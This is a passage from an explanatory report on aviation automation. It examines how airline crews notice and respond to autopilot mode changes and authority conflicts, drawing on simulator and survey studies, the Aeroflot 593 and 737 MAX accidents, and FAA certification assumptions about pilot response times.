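In the first row, crews are right nine times out of ten, but someone reading the accident files would conclude that they are usually wrong. Giving the automation more authority on that evidence would cause many more accidents. If crews were right in only 10% of conflicts and the automation usually prevailed, the accident files could instead make the automation look worse than it was.

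The loss comparison described earlier requires, for each automated function, the share of all conflicts in which each side is wrong, including conflicts that ended safely. The Trident's stick pusher was right in at least half of its activations in the air, but that figure does not apply to an autopilot in go-around mode or to MCAS with a faulty vane.

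## Whether crews notice in time who is controlling the aircraft

Experiments can test the assumptions about pilots behind each view of who should prevail, although accident counts cannot show which view is right. If crews are supposed to disconnect the autopilot before taking over, they have to know that it is on. If pushing on the controls disconnects it, pilots have to realise that they are now flying. If the computer blocks a pilot's command, the pilot needs to know why the aircraft isn't responding. If pilots share authority with the automation, they have to perceive what it is doing.

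### How crews discover a misunderstanding

According to Woods and Sarter, when crews misunderstand the automation, they mostly discover it from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays. A crew may realize that the wrong mode is active only when the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. By then they have lost some of the time they needed to correct the mistake.

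This conclusion came from a series of studies that Sarter and Woods extended to the A320. In a survey published in 1997, they collected A320 pilots' accounts of times the automation had surprised them. For a study published in 2000, A320 pilots flew a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a whole flight, including the radio calls and other duties that compete for attention. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on what was then one of the most automated airliners. Some pilots intervened late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suspected this was because the A320's automation did more on its own and its parts were more closely linked.

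In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking study of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots on a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice a mode that had changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the right label but didn't work out what it meant for the flight path.

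The Federal Aviation Administration recommends drawing attention to a newly active mode for about ten seconds, for example with a flashing box. This helps only pilots who haven't already looked at the mode label. In the Nagoya accident, the captain read "GO AROUND" aloud, so a flashing box would have added little.

Difficult events are more common in simulator scenarios than in service, so those scenarios can't show how often surprises happen on real flights. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each reported about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. These figures exclude surprises that pilots forgot or never noticed.

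In *Models of Automation surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used field data to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first is that a surprise results from a fault in an individual pilot's knowledge or attention. The second, called sensemaking, is that pilots keep building a plausible account of what is happening and are surprised when events no longer fit it. The data fitted sensemaking well. If this explanation is right, giving pilots a cue that plainly contradicts a mistaken account will achieve more than urging them to monitor harder.

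### Whether pilots can explain what they notice

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which automation was working properly but behaved unexpectedly, and asked them why it had done so. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. Of the five events, every pilot received the one at take-off, and each half of the group received two of the other four.

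| Event | Pilots | Gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 89 | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | 89 | 49% |
| Autopilot does not turn when told to, just after take-off | 178 | 48% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 89 | 29% |
| Aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 89 | 21% |

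(The abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.)

Pilots found it easiest to explain the overshoot of the radio beam, which could also happen to someone flying by hand. They did worst when the answer depended on calculations inside the flight management computer. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation made a significant difference, although the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418.

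A questionnaire can measure whether pilots understand an event, but not whether they would notice it in flight. These pilots already knew that something odd had happened, and they were not flying while they answered. However, they had no displays to consult, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew.

Supporters of the disconnect-first rule argue that pilots need not explain the autopilot's behaviour before switching it off. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), a simulator study, gives this argument some support. Pilots in the study seldom diagnosed a disturbance to their flight path, because they lacked the knowledge or the time, yet they generally completed the flight successfully. But the design of the displays made pilots slower to detect the disturbances, and the delay made the disturbances worse. A crew who disconnect late, as at Nagoya,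 also still have to realise that the aircraft is out of trim.

### Conflicts staged in a simulator

In the Toulouse trial described earlier, eight of ten pilots missed the first of three conflicts with an autopilot, and all ten noticed the other two. The signals the pilots could see and hear may help explain the difference, and *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes them for each conflict.

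In the first conflict, the aircraft was flying level when it came within five knots of its maximum speed. The autopilot began a climb of 1,000 feet a minute to slow it down. The only sign on the display was that the vertical speed turned red and no longer matched the selected value.

In the second case, the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnected. The chime warning of excessive speed suppressed the sound that normally announced a disconnection, because the designers had given the speed warning priority.

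In the third conflict, the autopilot stopped a descent and levelled off because its response to high speed clashed with the altitude the pilot had selected. This time the main flight display indicated the high-speed response. The pilots' experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours, and the conflicts differed in more than their signals, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of a sound. It does show that pilots can notice a conflict without understanding it, since only one claimed to understand the third.

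A person absorbed in a conflict may miss even a clear signal. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment in which a conflict with an automated system led to perseveration, where the operator kept pursuing a goal after it had stopped making sense. The operator's attention also narrowed. In a later simulator study of landings, Dehais and colleagues found that some pilots did not notice an audible landing gear alarm.

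If so, adding another alarm may not help. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* presents Ghost, an Airbus research program on ways to help pilots shift their attention. One idea from this line of research is to briefly remove the information the pilot is staring at and show the neglected information in its place. That could break the fixation, but a designer would have to be very sure that the pilot did not need the removed information.

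### Aeroflot 593, 23 March 1994

A month before Nagoya, the pilots of another Airbus did not notice that the autopilot had partly disengaged. Aeroflot flight 593, an A310 with 75 people on board, was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong at 10,100 metres (33,100 feet). It was night and the weather was good, according to the *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994).

The captain had let his children into the cockpit. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994* recounts that his daughter sat in the left seat while he used the autopilot to change the aircraft's heading. His son then took the seat for the same demonstration.

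The boy and the co-pilot both applied sustained force to their control wheels, which overrode the autopilot in roll and disconnected it from the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that bank the aircraft. The official causes, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include the failure of both the captain and the co-pilot to detect the disconnection. The autopilot was still controlling pitch and holding the altitude, while whoever was holding the wheels now controlled roll.

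The investigators thought the co-pilot could not easily have felt the change. The forces on his wheel were small, and he may have attributed any difference to the boy. The captain was out of his seat, talking to his daughter. As the aircraft banked further to the right, the pilots thought the autopilot had begun a holding pattern and tried to work out why.

Meanwhile the autopilot was using up the wing's remaining lift. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wing has to produce

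lift = weight / cos φ

The lift needed to hold altitude in a turn is 1.4 times the aircraft's weight at 45° of bank, twice its weight at 60° and nearly three times at 70°. To produce this lift, the autopilot kept raising the angle of attack until the aircraft began to shake. The aircraft then stalled and entered a spin, and everyone on board died.

The investigators said the A310 had no warning for this partial disconnection. Other accounts say a light came on without a sound and the crew missed it. The investigators also thought a strong signal of excessive bank could have alerted the crew earlier.

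The accident was exceptional because a child was at the controls, but a pilot leaning on the wheel could have disconnected the ailerons in the same way. A complete disconnection with a loud alarm would have been easier to recognise, as it would have been on Eastern 401. The Federal Aviation Administration now recommends a separate indication for each axis if a crew can engage the autopilot in one axis alone, and tells manufacturers to consider an alert when bank or pitch exceeds the autopilot's normal limits.

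### Response times assumed in certification

A manufacturer must also show that pilots can recover if the autopilot fails. Test pilots know the failure is coming, so the Federal Aviation Administration asks them to wait before responding. After a sudden failure, the circular normally allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise the problem. The test pilot then waits another three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, or one second on the approach. Below about 80 feet there is no further wait, because the pilot is presumably watching closely.

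Recognition of a slow failure starts only when the deviation is large enough to see on the instruments. According to the circular, a slow roll in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank alert. A slow roll went unrecognised in this way on Aeroflot 593. The circular also says that movement of the column or wheel alone should not count as the cue for recognition.

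Pilots are assumed to take two seconds in total to respond to a sudden failure on an approach. At Nagoya the stabilizer moved at about 0.4° a second, so disconnecting the autopilots after two seconds would have limited the unwanted trim to less than 1°. The crew took 31 seconds, and the unwanted trim reached 7°.

The first officer first pressed the trim switch about two seconds after the autopilots engaged. That was as quick as the circular assumes, but it was the wrong response for that mode. The circular's figures cover only the delay before a pilot acts and leave out time spent on actions that don't work. They also apply to failures, and the Nagoya autopilots had not failed.

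Surprise makes pilots slower to respond and more prone to mistakes. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment in which Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots three emergencies: a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When an event was unexpected, the pilots responded more slowly and were worse at following the correct procedure. Having a test pilot wait three seconds before responding can imitate the delay but not the mistakes, because the test pilot still knows exactly what to do.

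In 1995 an A310 flying from Chicago to Amsterdam climbed rapidly after its autopilot disconnected at 33,000 feet. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A95H0004* gives a maximum load of 1.94 g within five seconds of the disconnection and a climb rate that at times exceeded 12,000 feet a minute. A crew who took the four seconds that the circular assumes in cruise would have responded at about the time the load peaked.

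### The NTSB's criticism after the 737 MAX accidents

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on assumptions about pilots as well. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of them:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
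- Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would retrim at once, so that high control forces would not last for "any significant duration".

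The crews of the two accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight the evening before, did not behave like this. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain made his first trim input about three seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after it began, and reversed only part of the movement.

The NTSB's main objection was that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts, each of which could lead the crew to a different checklist. It compared these accidents with Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. There, too, a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the underlying problem, blocked airspeed probes.

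The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and manufacturers to reassess every other US-certified airliner, taking account of all the alerts that might accompany a failure. It asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It also wanted standards for systems that help crews identify the most urgent action, and then a requirement to install those systems. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

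The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an approved airliner, but it did not specify those times. It also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying airliners without an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. Congress later exempted the MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing improved the angle-of-attack data and gave crews a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

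Before the redesigned MAX returned to service, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had airline pilots with varied experience try the new procedures in a simulator. That was a fairer test than relying on test pilots, but it covered only one type of aircraft.

### Comparing the signals

A crew in an authority conflict needs to know that something is wrong, which controller is moving which surface, and what to do about it, but no single signal provides all of this information.

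| Signal | What the crew can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mode label | Which rule the autopilot is following | Pilots have to look at it and work out the consequences |
| Light | That a particular function has changed or failed | Easy to miss outside the pilot's view |
| Moving trim wheel | That the stabilizer is moving, and which way | Does not show why, and also moves in normal flight |
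| Sound | That something needs attention now | Another alarm may mask it, and its meaning may be unclear |
| Spoken message | What is happening or what to do | Takes time and competes with conversation |
| Force on the stick | That something opposes the pilot, and in which direction | Does not show the cause, and only the pilot holding the stick feels it |

Of these cues, a mode label shows most precisely what the autopilot is set to do, but the eye-tracking experiment suggests that it attracts attention poorly. Touch may attract attention better. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Sarter compared visual signals of unexpected mode changes with vibrations on the pilot's body. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster when they felt a vibration, and other visual tasks did not reduce its effect. Like the forces in haptic shared control, a vibration still has to direct the pilot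 to an explanation.

The removal of the A300-600's audible trim warning mattered at Nagoya because a sound reaches both pilots wherever they are looking. The Federal Aviation Administration requires a distinctive sound when the autopilot disconnects, and recommends that it continue until a pilot silences it or switches the autopilot back on. But the agency advises using sounds for ordinary mode changes only in special cases.

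A spoken message could both get the crew's attention and explain what is happening. "Autopilot trimming up" takes about a second and a half to say, during which the Nagoya stabilizer would have moved 0.6°. That short delay is acceptable if the crew understand the message at once. At Nagoya, the message would have corrected the captain's belief, if he held it, that the first officer was flying without the autopilot. A spoken message might have helped much less on the Lion Air flight, where the column was already vibrating and other alerts were competing for the crew's attention.

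### Warning the crew before the autopilot disconnects

When one pilot hands control to another, the first announces it and the second confirms. An autopilot, however, may disconnect before sounding its alarm. If it has been holding a large control input, the pilot feels the aircraft jolt as the alarm sounds.

The Federal Aviation Administration therefore recommends what it calls "bark before bite". If a pilot might need exceptional skill or alertness to fly the aircraft after a disconnection, the crew should receive an alert beforehand, normally a caution or a warning. The circular gives three situations to consider:

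- The autopilot is holding a sustained roll input, for example because of ice on one wing, unequal thrust or unbalanced fuel.
- It is holding a sustained pitch input, perhaps because the automatic trim has failed.
- The aircraft has gone beyond the autopilot's normal limits of bank or pitch.

The agency prefers the autopilot to stay on when the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot will instead disconnect itself, the alert has to come early enough for the crew to recognise the problem, put their hands on the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. No alert is needed when a system puts the aircraft out of trim on purpose, as some do before landing.

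How early is early enough depends on the crew. Suppose that a crew can safely handle 3° of unwanted stabilizer movement, and that the stabilizer moves at 0.4° a second. If they need t seconds to stop it, the alert has to sound when the unwanted movement reaches

3° − 0.4t

That is 2.2° for the two seconds assumed on an approach and 1.4° for the four seconds assumed in cruise. A crew who need more than 7.5 seconds would have to receive the alert before the stabilizer moved at all.

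An early alert is more likely to be a nuisance, because small, harmless trim errors are more common than large ones. The agency asks manufacturers to set thresholds that avoid nuisance alerts, but gives no figures. Suppose that a dangerous trim conflict occurs on one flight in 100,000 and that the alert sounds needlessly on one flight in 1,000. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would, on average, hear a needless alert every two years and a useful one every 200. Most pilots would never hear a useful one in their careers, and might reasonably learn to ignore the alert.

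The alert suggested earlier would sound only when the pilot and the trim opposed each other, so it should give fewer needless warnings. But it would still depend on a surprised crew choosing the right response within a few seconds. Stopping the trim automatically would give them more time.
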